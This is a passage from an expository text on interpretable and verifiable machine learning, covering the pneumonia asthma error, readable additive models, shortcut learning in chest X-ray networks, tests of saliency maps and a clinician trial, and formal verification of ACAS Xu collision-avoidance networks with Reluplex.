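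According to Caruana and colleagues, the program had learned a strange rule, that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The pattern was real. Hospitals considered patients with asthma so vulnerable that they usually sent them straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than average. Caruana (2017) adds in the slides *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling* that people with asthma also tend to seek help sooner. But a model that uses the pattern to decide whom to admit would send home some of the patients who most need a hospital bed.

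The researchers inferred this error without looking inside the network. They reasoned that if the rule program had picked up the pattern, the more accurate network must have done so too. They could have fixed it by retraining the network without the asthma patients, removing asthma from its inputs, or relabelling those patients as deaths. But they worried about what else the network might have learned. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received more aggressive care, for example, the network might predict a lower risk for them, and no readable rule had revealed that. The team chose logistic regression for the planned trial. It had also learned the wrong pattern for asthma, but the error was in a single negative weight, which anyone could change to zero or to a positive number.

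A participant gave this account about twenty years after the event. Neither the 1995 paper nor the 1997 one reports the asthma rule, though both list asthma among their variables. The pattern is well supported, because Caruana and colleagues found it again in the same records with a new method. But the rejection of networks was less final than this account suggests. In 2005 Cooper and colleagues, including Caruana, presented another network as their best model and estimated that following its advice might save American hospitals about $1.5 billion a year. They called the estimate preliminary and wanted an experimental study first.

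The team's reason for caution also differs from the argument from opacity, which is about who could answer for a death after it happened. The researchers wanted to find dangerous errors before anyone died, and they would have wanted this even if a court had been ready to hold the hospital fully responsible.

### A shift caused by using the model

The asthma error is a distributional shift, but an unusual one, because the model's own use would bring it about. Some invented numbers make this clear. Suppose 4% of pneumonia patients with asthma die if they get intensive care and 20% die with lighter care. If hospitals give intensive care to 90% of them, the death rate in the records is:

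0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 20% = 5.6%

This is about half the average for all patients, so the model rates people with asthma as low risk. If doctors follow its advice and send them all home, none of them gets intensive care and their death rate rises to 20%. The patients arriving at the hospital are the same as before, so importance weighting, which corrects only for covariate shift, would not change the model. But the relation between asthma and death has changed, because it depended on the treatment.

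Testing on more records from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem. The asthma patients in those records had also received intensive care and generally survived, so ranking them as low-risk would have improved the model's AUC. Records made before the model came into use could not show what happened to patients sent home because of its predictions.

In 1997, Cooper and colleagues stated the underlying assumption that a patient with a very low chance of dying in hospital would also have a very low chance of dying at home. They had no good way to check this. Randomly assigning patients to hospital or home would have provided the ideal data, but they rejected that as unethical because some severely ill people would have been treated at home. The later dataset did include patients treated at home, but the assumption still mattered. Of the 394 test patients for whom the 2005 network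 recommended home treatment, 132 had been treated in hospital, and nobody knows how they would have fared at home.

So the error lay in the data and in the plan for using the model, and it would have existed even if every model had been readable. Caruana makes this point by noting that the same model would suit a health insurer, which wants to know how many patients will die under the care they normally get. For that purpose, asthma does predict survival. Readability did not prevent the mistake, but it turned a general worry about inpatient data into a specific claim about asthma that a doctor could recognise as dangerous.

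A trial might have revealed the same thing. Cooper and his colleagues suggested giving the model's advice to only some doctors and comparing the two groups' patients. They mention a controlled trial with 1,743 pneumonia patients in which doctors who saw a model's predictions used fewer hospital resources without harming anyone. But in a trial of a flawed network, its errors could have come to light through patients' deaths, which the team wanted to avoid.

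### Generalized additive models

Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues went back to the 14,199 patients with a type of model that is more flexible than logistic regression but still readable. A generalized additive model gives each finding its own curve and adds up the results. Their version, called GA²M, also allows some terms that depend on two findings at once:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

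Here y is 1 if the patient died and 0 otherwise, so E[y] is the predicted probability of death, p. The function g converts p to log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), a scale on which separate contributions can be added. The constant β₀ is the starting score. Each fⱼ is a curve for one finding, such as age, and each fᵢⱼ is a heat map for a pair, such as age and cancer. Training determines the curves and maps. The pneumonia model had 56 terms, one for each of the 46 findings and 10 for pairs chosen from the 1,035 possible.

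The age curve shows how much a patient's age adds to or subtracts from the risk score. Being under 50 lowers the score by about 0.27. After 50, the contribution of age rises, crossing zero at about 70 and reaching +0.35 at 86. If the starting score is −2.2, which corresponds to a risk of 10%, and every other term is zero, a 40-year-old scores −2.47, a risk of about 7.8%, and an 86-year-old scores −1.85, a risk of about 13.6%. A doctor who disagrees can point to the part of the curve she thinks is wrong.

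The asthma term again lowered the predicted risk. An expert could delete it, or redraw it so that asthma raised the risk, without changing the other terms. Deleting asthma from the data and retraining is less safe, because the model may then assign part of its effect to related findings such as wheezing. In his slides, Caruana insists on keeping suspicious findings in the model, where people can see them. The model also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, possibly because they too got earlier or more aggressive care. The original team had not recognised these two patterns.

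Some of the curves revealed oddities in the records. The heart-rate curve was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute because no patient had a recorded rate in that range. The database had stored both normal and missing values as zero.

But a readable model shows how predicted risk changes with age, not why, so a doctor still has to find out whether the model should use age that way. The risk jumped at about 67, and Caruana and colleagues wondered whether retirement or a change of insurance was responsible. They had no explanation they trusted for another jump at 86. They warn that all the model's terms reflect correlations and that some details may be accidents of the data.

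Caruana and colleagues compared the AUC of five methods on the pneumonia data and on a much larger problem, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of discharge.

| Method | Pneumonia deaths | Readmissions |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forests | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees (LogitBoost) | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Additive model, single terms | 0.854 | 0.780 |
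| GA²M | 0.858 | 0.783 |

Random forests and boosted trees combine many decision trees and are hard to read. The comparison leaves out the neural network that was kept out of the clinic. If the network's lead over logistic regression was about 0.02, it scored roughly 0.863, which would put GA²M about 0.005 behind. This estimate is rough because it rests on a rounded figure and a network from the 1990s, but it suggests that the team could have had a readable model with very little loss of accuracy.

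### Rudin's case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, drew a general rule from results like this one. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues that people who make decisions about health or liberty should use models that are readable from the start. She rejects the common alternative, post-hoc explanation, in which a second method explains a decision the black box has already made.

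Rudin objects that the second method can't be entirely right. If it matched the black box everywhere, people could use it instead. If it matches 90% of the time, it is wrong about one case in ten, and nobody knows which. Even a close match may give the wrong reasons. Rudin imagines a program that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal record. Because both are correlated with race in the data, a second model could reproduce most of the program's predictions from race. Anyone who used that model to explain a prediction would wrongly tell the defendant that the program had used his race.

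Rudin also calls it a myth that readable models have to be less accurate, at least for data that come as a table of meaningful variables. One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate the risk of re-arrest. A model with three rules, based on age and the number of past crimes, was equally accurate. COMPAS is secret because its owner doesn't disclose how it works, so we can learn little from it about networks that even their designers can't read, but it does show that a complicated formula may add little accuracy.

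She gives another reason from her work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. The larger gains came when her team read the models, then found and corrected mistakes in the data. A comparison on a fixed dataset does not show this benefit, and it would not have revealed the gaps in the heart-rate records.

*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) goes further and questions whether a black box is ever necessary for a high-stakes decision. Rudin accepts that such cases might exist, though she had not encountered one.

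For tables of named variables, the pneumonia research mostly supports Rudin. All eight methods were close in accuracy in 1997, and the best readable models later matched or nearly matched the unreadable ones. But the research also shows why many researchers believe in a trade-off between accuracy and readability. Caruana and colleagues begin their paper by saying that people often have to choose between the two, and on the readmission data logistic regression scored 0.03 below boosted trees. GA²M closed that gap but was harder to read. Its readmission model had more than 4,000 terms, while Rudin cites research suggesting that people can handle about seven things at once. Caruana and colleagues therefore showed the terms that mattered most for one patient at a time. One patient with a 93% predicted risk had been admitted 19 times in the past year. This helps a doctor with that patient, but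 it doesn't let anyone check the whole model for another asthma rule.

The network's small lead in accuracy means little if nobody can find out how much of it comes from mistakes like the asthma rule. Small differences in accuracy can matter when a disease is common. Cooper and colleagues calculated that each percentage-point fall in admissions from emergency departments would save about $89 million a year, so a hospital that gives up even 0.01 of AUC for readability could waste money, and perhaps lives. But the network's lead was measured on patients who had received hospital care, and in that test the asthma error counted as a success.

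These comparisons used methods from 2018 or earlier, so they can't show whether a newer network would produce a larger gap on the same kind of tabular data.

### Images and language

Rudin's rule is harder to apply to computer vision. She accepts that deep learning has brought major gains there and that readability is harder to define for images. But she thinks designers can build some forms of readability into a network without losing accuracy.

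A doctor can interpret an additive model's curve for age because age means something to her. In a photograph, each input is only the brightness of one colour at one point, so she would learn nothing from a curve for it. Even a small photograph would have more than 11 billion possible pairs of inputs, and terms for those pairs might still not be enough, because a shape usually depends on many pixels together. Similarly, a single pair term can detect that the insulin pump's two sensors disagree, but pair terms would fail if the pump had to respond to an odd number of high readings from three sensors. Language raises a similar problem, since a word's meaning can depend on several others in the sentence.

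The pneumonia models avoided all this because a person had already read the X-rays, and the records listed the findings by name, such as a collapsed lung or fluid around the lung. The models only had to weigh those findings. A program that reads X-rays directly has no such list to start from.

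## Chest X-ray networks and the tools meant to explain them

A program that reads X-rays directly is usually a convolutional network, a kind of deep neural network that slides small grids of weights across an image and records how strongly each patch matches them. Training rewards the network for matching the labels, without specifying that pneumonia is in the lungs, so any feature that tends to accompany a label will help, whether or not a doctor would consider it relevant. Researchers call reliance on such features shortcut learning. The asthma error was also a shortcut, but asthma was listed by name in the records, while the features a network finds in an image have no labels.

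### A test across three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, looked for shortcuts in 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained one version of a neural network with almost seven million weights on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both. They tested each version on new patients from the hospitals it was trained on and from the others. The table gives the AUC for pneumonia.

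| Trained on | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | NIH and Mount Sinai mixed | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Networks trained on X-rays from NIH or Mount Sinai did worse on X-rays from the other hospital than on those from their own. Their lower scores on the Indiana X-rays could be due to chance, since only 39 of those images showed pneumonia.

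The AUC of 0.931 is odd because the network trained on both sets scored far better on the mixture than on either hospital's patients alone. An average of the two hospitals' scores could not exceed both, but AUC compares pairs of patients, and many pairs in the mixture consist of one patient from each hospital. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and only 1.2% of the NIH ones, so knowing the hospital helps greatly in ranking those pairs.

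A rule that ignores the X-ray and gives every Mount Sinai patient a higher risk than every NIH patient shows how much the hospital alone can predict. In the study's mixed test, about 92% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the images without pneumonia came from NIH. Among pairs of one patient with pneumonia and one without, the rule therefore ranks 0.92 × 0.80, or about 74%, correctly. In about another 25%, both patients come from the same hospital, so the rule ties them, and a tie counts as half. The total is about 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861, higher than any network trained at one hospital scored on that hospital's own patients.

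The team trained another network only to tell the hospitals apart, and it correctly identified 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right. Cropping out the token would not have solved the problem, because when the team divided NIH images into 49 squares, about 36 squares on average were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence. Other clues may have included traces of the scanner or of image compression.

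Even a network built for a single hospital could use clues of this kind. At Mount Sinai, a network could separate portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. Pneumonia was more common on the wards. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the system stored one department's images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they went through the images by hand.

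The evidence so far shows only that the pneumonia network could have used the hospital as a clue. To test whether it did, Zech and colleagues put together sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and changed only how the cases were divided between the hospitals. When the rates were equal, the network scored 0.739 on new patients from the two hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the hospital strongly predicted pneumonia, with rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the score rose to 0.899 on the two hospitals but fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

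The result shows that the test score overstated how well the network would do elsewhere, not that such networks fail outside the hospitals whose data they were trained on. A buyer who expected 0.931 would have got something closer to 0.815. In the original data, the network trained on both hospitals also had the highest score in Indiana, although the small number of cases makes that uncertain. Some of the difference in pneumonia rates may come from the labels, because the software that sorted Mount Sinai's reports counted pneumonia as present when a radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility.

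Later work has found the same reliance on shortcuts in other medical models. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (2024) describes a model for predicting deaths in intensive care that treated a priest's visit as a strong sign of imminent death. It also discusses DeGrave and colleagues' finding that networks for detecting COVID-19 on X-rays relied on shortcuts. *Mask of Truth* (2025) warns that shortcuts still inflate reported accuracy, and that methods for detecting them often look for a single known type of bias. The 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Pneumonia* listed models with AUCs as high as 0.995 but advised caution, since such scores may come from leaked test data or small, unrepresentative samples. Most of the studies it covered used old records, and very few followed new patients.

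*An Exploratory Study*, an October 2026 paper on language models that interpret urological images, cites evidence that these newer models also use irrelevant parts of a picture. Its own test used only 16 images, too few to reveal much about how often this happens.

### How Grad-CAM draws a heat map

If a network might be relying on a metal token, an obvious remedy is to show the doctor which parts of the X-ray most influenced its output. A saliency map is meant to do this by colouring those parts. It is a post-hoc explanation, the kind Rudin rejects. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) designed Grad-CAM, one of the best-known methods, to work on many convolutional networks without retraining them.

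Grad-CAM starts from the last convolutional layer. That layer holds a stack of grids called feature maps, each of which records where in the image a certain pattern turned up and how strongly. Write Aᵏ for the k-th feature map, Aᵏᵢⱼ for its value in row i and column j, and yᶜ for the network's score for a diagnosis c, such as pneumonia. The method first measures how much the score would change if each value in the map rose slightly. This rate of change is the gradient, ∂yᶜ/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ. Averaging the gradients over all Z squares of the map gives the map one weight:

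αₖᶜ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂yᶜ/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

The method then multiplies each map by its weight, adds the results square by square, and replaces negative totals with zero. ReLU is the usual name for that last step, the same max(0, z) as in the insulin-pump network:

Lᶜ = ReLU(Σₖ αₖᶜ Aᵏ)

A made-up network has three feature maps of four squares each. One map responds to haze in the lung, another to the metal token and the third to clear lung. The gradients for the token map are 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, so its weight is their average, 0.6. The haze map has a weight of 0.3. The clear-lung map's weight is negative, −0.4, because clear lung counts against pneumonia.

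| Square | Haze (× 0.3) | Token (× 0.6) | Clear lung (× −0.4) | Sum | Heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Top right | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 2 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.1 | 0 |

Software stretches this grid over the X-ray and colours the high values red. Here the reddest square contains the token, so a doctor would have reason to distrust the prediction. But the map leaves the bottom right square blank, because the clear lung there outweighs some haze. She couldn't tell from the map that either had affected the prediction. In a real network the feature maps also have no names, so the table would have no column headings, and she would have to guess what about a red region mattered.

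The map is also coarse. The network Zech and colleagues used ends in a 7-by-7 grid, so on an image 224 pixels wide each square covers 32 by 32 pixels, which can easily include a rib, a vessel and a patch of infection. Selvaraju and colleagues offered a sharper version, Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the heat map by a fine-grained map from another method, Guided Backpropagation. In their experiments with ordinary photographs, the explanations helped untrained people tell a stronger network from a weaker one even when both gave the same answers.

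### Tests of heat maps

A map can look sensible without faithfully identifying what caused the output. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that a faithful map must at least depend on what the network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another, starting from the output, which destroys what the network had learned. If the map stays the same, it can't have been showing what the network had learned.

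Maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM stayed the same when the network's weights were randomised. Plain gradients and ordinary Grad-CAM passed the test, since their maps changed with the weights. Some other methods gave mixed results. In maps for a picture of a bird, the bird's outline remained visible after several rounds of randomising, although the maps' values had changed a good deal. Adebayo and colleagues point out that a simple edge detector, which uses no information from any network, produces pictures much like some of these maps.

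In a second test, they shuffled the labels before training, so the network had to memorise wrong answers. They compare this to assigning diagnoses to CT scans at random. A map that still looks reasonable after that can't be explaining how the scan relates to the disease. The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed again, but Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant. An analyst judging by eye could easily have accepted its map.

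*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objects that the sanity-check results depend on the images. In a photograph of one bird, a map may highlight the bird regardless of what the network has learned, because there is little else to highlight. The paper's experiments therefore used images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and networks trained to label only one of them. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both passed on these tasks. This weakens the case against Guided Backpropagation, but it doesn't establish that any method is faithful on a chest X-ray. Establishing that would require knowing the correct map, which the paper concedes is generally unknown.

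Researchers can also compare the maps with outlines drawn by radiologists. Adriel Saporta, Pranav Rajpurkar and colleagues did this for seven methods in a 2022 study, summarised in Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform*. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on chest X-rays, such as fluid around the lung, and three others outlined them independently as a human benchmark. The team measured the overlap between outlines and also counted "hits", where the hottest point of a map fell inside the first pair's outline.

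Grad-CAM did best of the seven methods, but on average its overlap was 24% lower than the human standard and its hit rate was 29% lower. It did worst on small or irregular findings. For lung lesions, which a tired doctor might want help finding, the overlap was 76% lower. On two findings, including collapsed lung tissue, its overlap was higher than that of the second group of radiologists. Ridley, in *Solving the 'black box'*, quotes the team's conclusion that the maps are "not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions".

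These results are harder to interpret than they seem. The network was excellent at detecting support devices such as tubes and pacemakers, with an AUC of 0.969, yet the hottest point on the Grad-CAM map landed on the device only about 36% of the time. The map may be a poor one of a network that relied on the device, which would be a reason to replace the map, or a good one of a network that relied on something else, which would be a reason to replace the network. Comparison with radiologists can't distinguish these cases, because even a perfectly faithful map would score badly if the network relied on metal tokens.

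### The Jabbour trial

Even a flawed map might help a doctor. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested this on 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each clinician read nine descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including their symptoms and chest X-rays, and judged whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Six of the nine came with a model's prediction. The Hospitalist reports that the researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see each prediction with an explanation, in the form of a heat map on the X-ray, and 231 to see the prediction alone.

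Some predictions came from a reasonably accurate model and some from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. The heat map indirectly exposed this bias by highlighting features such as low bone density, which is common in old people and has nothing to do with pneumonia.

The outcome was accuracy, meaning the share of all the clinicians' assessments that were correct.

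| What clinicians saw | Accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 73% | |
| Sound model | 75.9% | +2.9 points |
| Sound model with heat map | 77.4% | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat map | about 64% | about −9 points |

The heat maps recovered only 2.3 of the 11.3 points of accuracy lost with the biased model, a difference that Healthcare Dive notes was not statistically significant. A sound model with a heat map added 4.4 points, so about two assessments with it would be needed to offset one with the biased model and its heat map. The clinicians had been right nearly three-quarters of the time on their own, so many must have given up a correct judgement for the model's wrong one.

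The trial shows a different kind of failure from those in the randomisation tests. These maps did point to irrelevant parts of the image, but the clinicians still followed the predictions. In Malcom and Smith, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour says that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. Nobody can tell from a coloured patch over some bones that the model is using the patient's age. The pneumonia researchers could object to the asthma rule because it was written in words. A sentence such as "this model raises the risk for everyone over 80" might have alerted the clinicians too, but the trial did not test one.

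The study was also a survey in which participants could not examine the patient or ask a colleague, and the bias was stronger than a product should have, so the size of the loss may not be the same on a ward. The heat maps' failure to help is harder to dismiss, because a crude bias should have been easier to spot than a subtle one.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 systematic review, provides more recent and similar evidence. In one experiment it describes, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with a prediction, then with a prediction and a saliency map. The prediction raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding the map raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not statistically significant. In another experiment, 118 people who were not medical experts understood and trusted counterfactual explanations more than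 two kinds of highlighting. A counterfactual explanation shows how the image would have to differ for the network to change its answer. Greater trust does not mean greater accuracy, however, and the clinicians in the Jabbour trial trusted the biased model too much. The review rated only eight of its studies, under 16%, as having a low risk of bias.

### Whether medicine needs explanations

Two influential papers conclude, for different reasons, that doctors should rely on testing rather than on explanations. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argue that present methods cannot justify a decision about a single patient. The region that a heat map highlights on an X-ray usually contains both relevant and irrelevant details, and the map doesn't show which of them the model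 used. The doctor then assumes it used whatever she would have looked for herself. They accept that explanations can help developers audit a model as a whole, but for decisions about individual patients they recommend thorough validation.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), Alex John London argues that a network should be justified the same way as a medical treatment, by careful evidence that patients do better with it. He points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and that they still prescribe lithium without fully knowing why it steadies a patient's mood. Meanwhile, other treatments with a convincing theory behind them have turned out to be useless or harmful.

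The comparison with drugs seriously challenges the argument from opacity, because few people would ban lithium. But it works less well for a network whose accuracy depends on the scanner. A lithium tablet has the same chemistry in Indiana as in New York, although patients differ. A network's inputs can change when a hospital changes how it stores its images, and an earlier trial would not cover the new ones. London's defenders can reply that this calls for longer testing in more places, and Zech and colleagues also recommend trials at a variety of sites.

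Even testing at other hospitals would not expose every shortcut. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by putting a tube into the chest, so many X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" show the tube. Zech and colleagues warn that a network could learn to detect tubes. It might then do well at every hospital that tested it on ordinary records, but miss a collapsed lung in an emergency patient who has no tube yet. Someone has to suspect that the network relies on the tube before they can design a test without it. An explanation can prompt that suspicion, as it did with the priest's visit.

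*Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2023) argues from the doctor's position. If her model had learned the asthma error and gave her only a risk score, she would have no way to notice the error.

The evidence suggests that explanations help engineers more than doctors. Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI* cites a study of 20 organisations that used explanation methods mostly internally, so engineers could check their models and look for spurious correlations. An engineer has time to compare hundreds of maps and can retrain the network if most of them highlight a corner of the image, whereas the clinicians in the Jabbour trial had one map for one patient. Brookings concludes that explanation may be necessary for trust but probably isn't enough without testing, independent audits and liability.

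For accountability, though, the single patient is often the one who counts. Zech and colleagues set their networks to catch about 95% of pneumonia cases, as a screening tool might. At that setting, the network trained on both hospitals caught 38 of the 39 cases in Indiana, but it also flagged about 2,900 of the 3,768 images without pneumonia. A regulator could use these figures to decide whether a hospital should have bought the tool at all. (It probably shouldn't have, since a screen that flags more than three-quarters of all patients saves little work.)

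Suppose that the 39th patient went home and died. Her family would learn from the same figures that the tool misses about one case in 39, but not whether her pneumonia was too faint for anyone to see or whether the network gave her a low score because her X-ray looked as if it came from a hospital with few pneumonia cases. If the pneumonia was too faint, perhaps nobody did anything wrong, but if the score depended on the hospital, the manufacturer sold a network with a defect that it could have looked for. An investigator could cover the metal token and run the network again to see whether the result changed. But when most of the picture carries traces of the hospital, covering them all would also cover the lungs.

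A drug trial leaves a similar gap. It can show that a drug harms one patient in a thousand without explaining why it harmed a particular patient. People accept this in medicine, partly because the company must answer for how it tested the drug and what it told doctors. The same arrangement can work for a network. Whether the forum also needs the reason for a particular output depends on what it has to decide. A regulator doesn't need it to withdraw a tool with a bad record, but a court might need it to decide whether a defect caused a death.

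### Authorised devices

Although this dispute continues, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses medical devices, said in January 2025 that it had authorised more than 1,000 devices that use AI. According to *Mask of Truth*, AI has become standard in certain imaging applications as such approvals have grown. *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care*, a 2026 review, cites opacity as a reason doctors have been slow to adopt deep learning in high-stakes settings. Both may be right, since a hospital can accept an opaque program that flags X-rays for a radiologist and refuse one that advises on a patient in shock.

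Malcom and Smith report that FDA guidance calls for the logic of AI models to be transparent or explainable, so that clinicians can review the reasoning behind a recommendation. The guidance is not legally binding, and a manufacturer might try to meet it with a heat map, the kind of explanation that failed to protect clinicians in the Jabbour trial from a biased model. Test results from outside hospitals, with the types of scanner and patient covered, would give a buyer better warning of the problem that Zech and colleagues found.

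## Neural networks for aircraft collision avoidance

Amodei and colleagues noted in 2016 that researchers had formally verified the US aircraft collision avoidance system, but that such proofs were often not feasible for modern machine learning. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system satisfies a stated property for every input in a given range, whereas a test covers only the inputs tried. Less than a year later, a Stanford team proved such properties for small neural networks designed to prevent aircraft collisions.

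### From a table to a network

Large commercial aircraft carry a collision avoidance system called TCAS. Engineers have been developing a newer family, ACAS X, which includes a version for unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu. NASA flew ACAS Xu on a drone in 2014. When another aircraft (the intruder) comes near, the part of ACAS Xu that handles horizontal manoeuvres issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3.

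Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, explain that ACAS Xu looks up its advisory in a table. Seven quantities describe each situation: the intruder's distance, direction and heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The table divides these into a grid of 120 million points and stores a score for each advisory at each point, for a total of 600 million numbers. These take up more than 2 gigabytes, even after the designers shrank the original table by a factor of 180. Older aircraft computers need a table smaller than about 120 megabytes, and certifying new hardware is slow and expensive.

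The table isn't a black box in the sense used here, even though nobody could read its 600 million numbers, because its designers know where each number came from. They wrote down a model of the encounter, with the aims of avoiding collisions and limiting needless alerts, and computed the scores with a standard method called dynamic programming. If a regulator asks why the table recommends "strong left" at some point, the designers can answer that turning hard left had the best expected result under their model, and she can question the model.

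Julian and colleagues trained a neural network to reproduce the scores after simpler methods had failed. A linear formula did about as badly as always guessing the average, and decision trees of up to 100 megabytes chose the wrong advisory in more than 6% of situations. The network needed only 2.4 megabytes. Ordinary training made its scores accurate but often changed which advisory ranked first, so the team penalised errors more heavily when they could change the ranking. This raised the share of the table's turning advisories that the network preserved from 72–74% to 90–94%. In simulated encounters, the network did better than the table on most measures of safety and efficiency, partly because it smoothed out jumps between grid points.

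The network's opacity matters most where its output differs from the table's. When both output "strong left", the designers can still give the table's justification, but when the network outputs something else, they can say only that training left an error there, even though the network's output may be better than the table's.

The researchers later replaced the single network with 45 smaller ones, each for a particular combination of previous advisory and time until loss of separation. Each network has five inputs and 300 hidden units in six layers. If the layers are equal in size, each network has about 13,000 weights, compared with almost seven million in the X-ray network that Zech and colleagues tested.

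Engineers can compare the networks with the table at every grid point, but a real encounter usually falls between those points. Earlier certification work on collision avoidance used 1.5 million simulated encounters. If a network made no mistakes in them, engineers could be 95% confident only that it fails in fewer than about two encounters per million, and only for encounters like the simulated ones.

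### How Reluplex searches for a violation

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that takes a network and a rule and searches for an input that breaks the rule. The rule must consist of bounds on the inputs and outputs. For example, if the intruder's distance and direction lie within certain limits, "clear of conflict" must not get the best score. If the program finds a violation, anyone can confirm it by running the network on that input. The program can also prove that no violation exists.

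The two insulin-pump networks show what this adds to testing, since they gave the same answers on all four normal inputs. The counting network computes h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) and y = h₁ − 2h₂. The comparing network computes h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁) and y = h₁ + h₂. Suppose the pump halts at any output of 0.5 or more, and the engineers want to prove that it keeps running whenever the two readings, each between 0 and 1, differ by at most 0.1. Reluplex searches for a pair of such readings that produces an output of at least 0.5.

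Reluplex treats the sum entering a hidden unit and the result leaving it as separate numbers, and lets them disagree for a while. For the counting network, the search could go like this:

1. Both readings and both hidden results start at 0, so y is 0, which is too low for a violation. Raising the result of h₁ to 0.5 brings y up to 0.5.
2. The sum entering h₁ is still 0, which doesn't match its result. Setting both readings to 0.25 raises the sum to 0.5.
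3. The sum entering h₂ is now 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, and its result is 0, as it should be.

Everything now fits, so the rule is false. Two sensors that agree on a reading of 0.25 would halt the pump.

The comparing network satisfies the rule, so no such repair can succeed. Proving this requires handling the ReLU function, max(0, z), whose bend at zero gives each unit two cases. A unit is active when its sum is positive and inactive when its sum is negative, and either case fits at exactly zero. Once the program fixes a case for every unit, only linear equations and inequalities remain, which the simplex method, a long-established algorithm, solves efficiently. Two units give four combinations of cases. The difference d = x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.1 and 0.1.

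| h₁ | h₂ | Possible d | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Inactive | 0 to 0.1 | d, at most 0.1 |
| Inactive | Active | −0.1 to 0 | −d, at most 0.1 |
| Active | Active | 0 | 0 |
| Inactive | Inactive | 0 | 0 |

The output never reaches 0.5, so the rule holds. These four short calculations cover infinitely many pairs of readings, including faulty ones that no engineer thought to test.

Each extra unit doubles the number of combinations. Ten units give 1,024, and the 300 units of an ACAS Xu network give about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues also prove that the general problem is NP-complete. They show how to turn any logical puzzle of a well-known type into a question about a ReLU network, so a method that was fast on every network would also quickly solve a huge class of problems with no known fast method.

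Reluplex therefore tries to avoid splitting into cases, and splits on a unit only after repairing it five times. It also works out the range of each sum. In the counting network, x₁ + x₂ can't be negative, so h₁ needs only one case. On the ACAS Xu networks, splitting on about 10% of the units often settled all the others. In a comparison on eight simple problems, the best of five existing solvers solved three within a four-hour limit, while Reluplex solved all eight in at most 93 seconds each.

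### Results for ACAS Xu

Katz and colleagues then tested ten more demanding rules.

| Rule | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never ranks worst | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" (two rules) | 42 for each | All proved |
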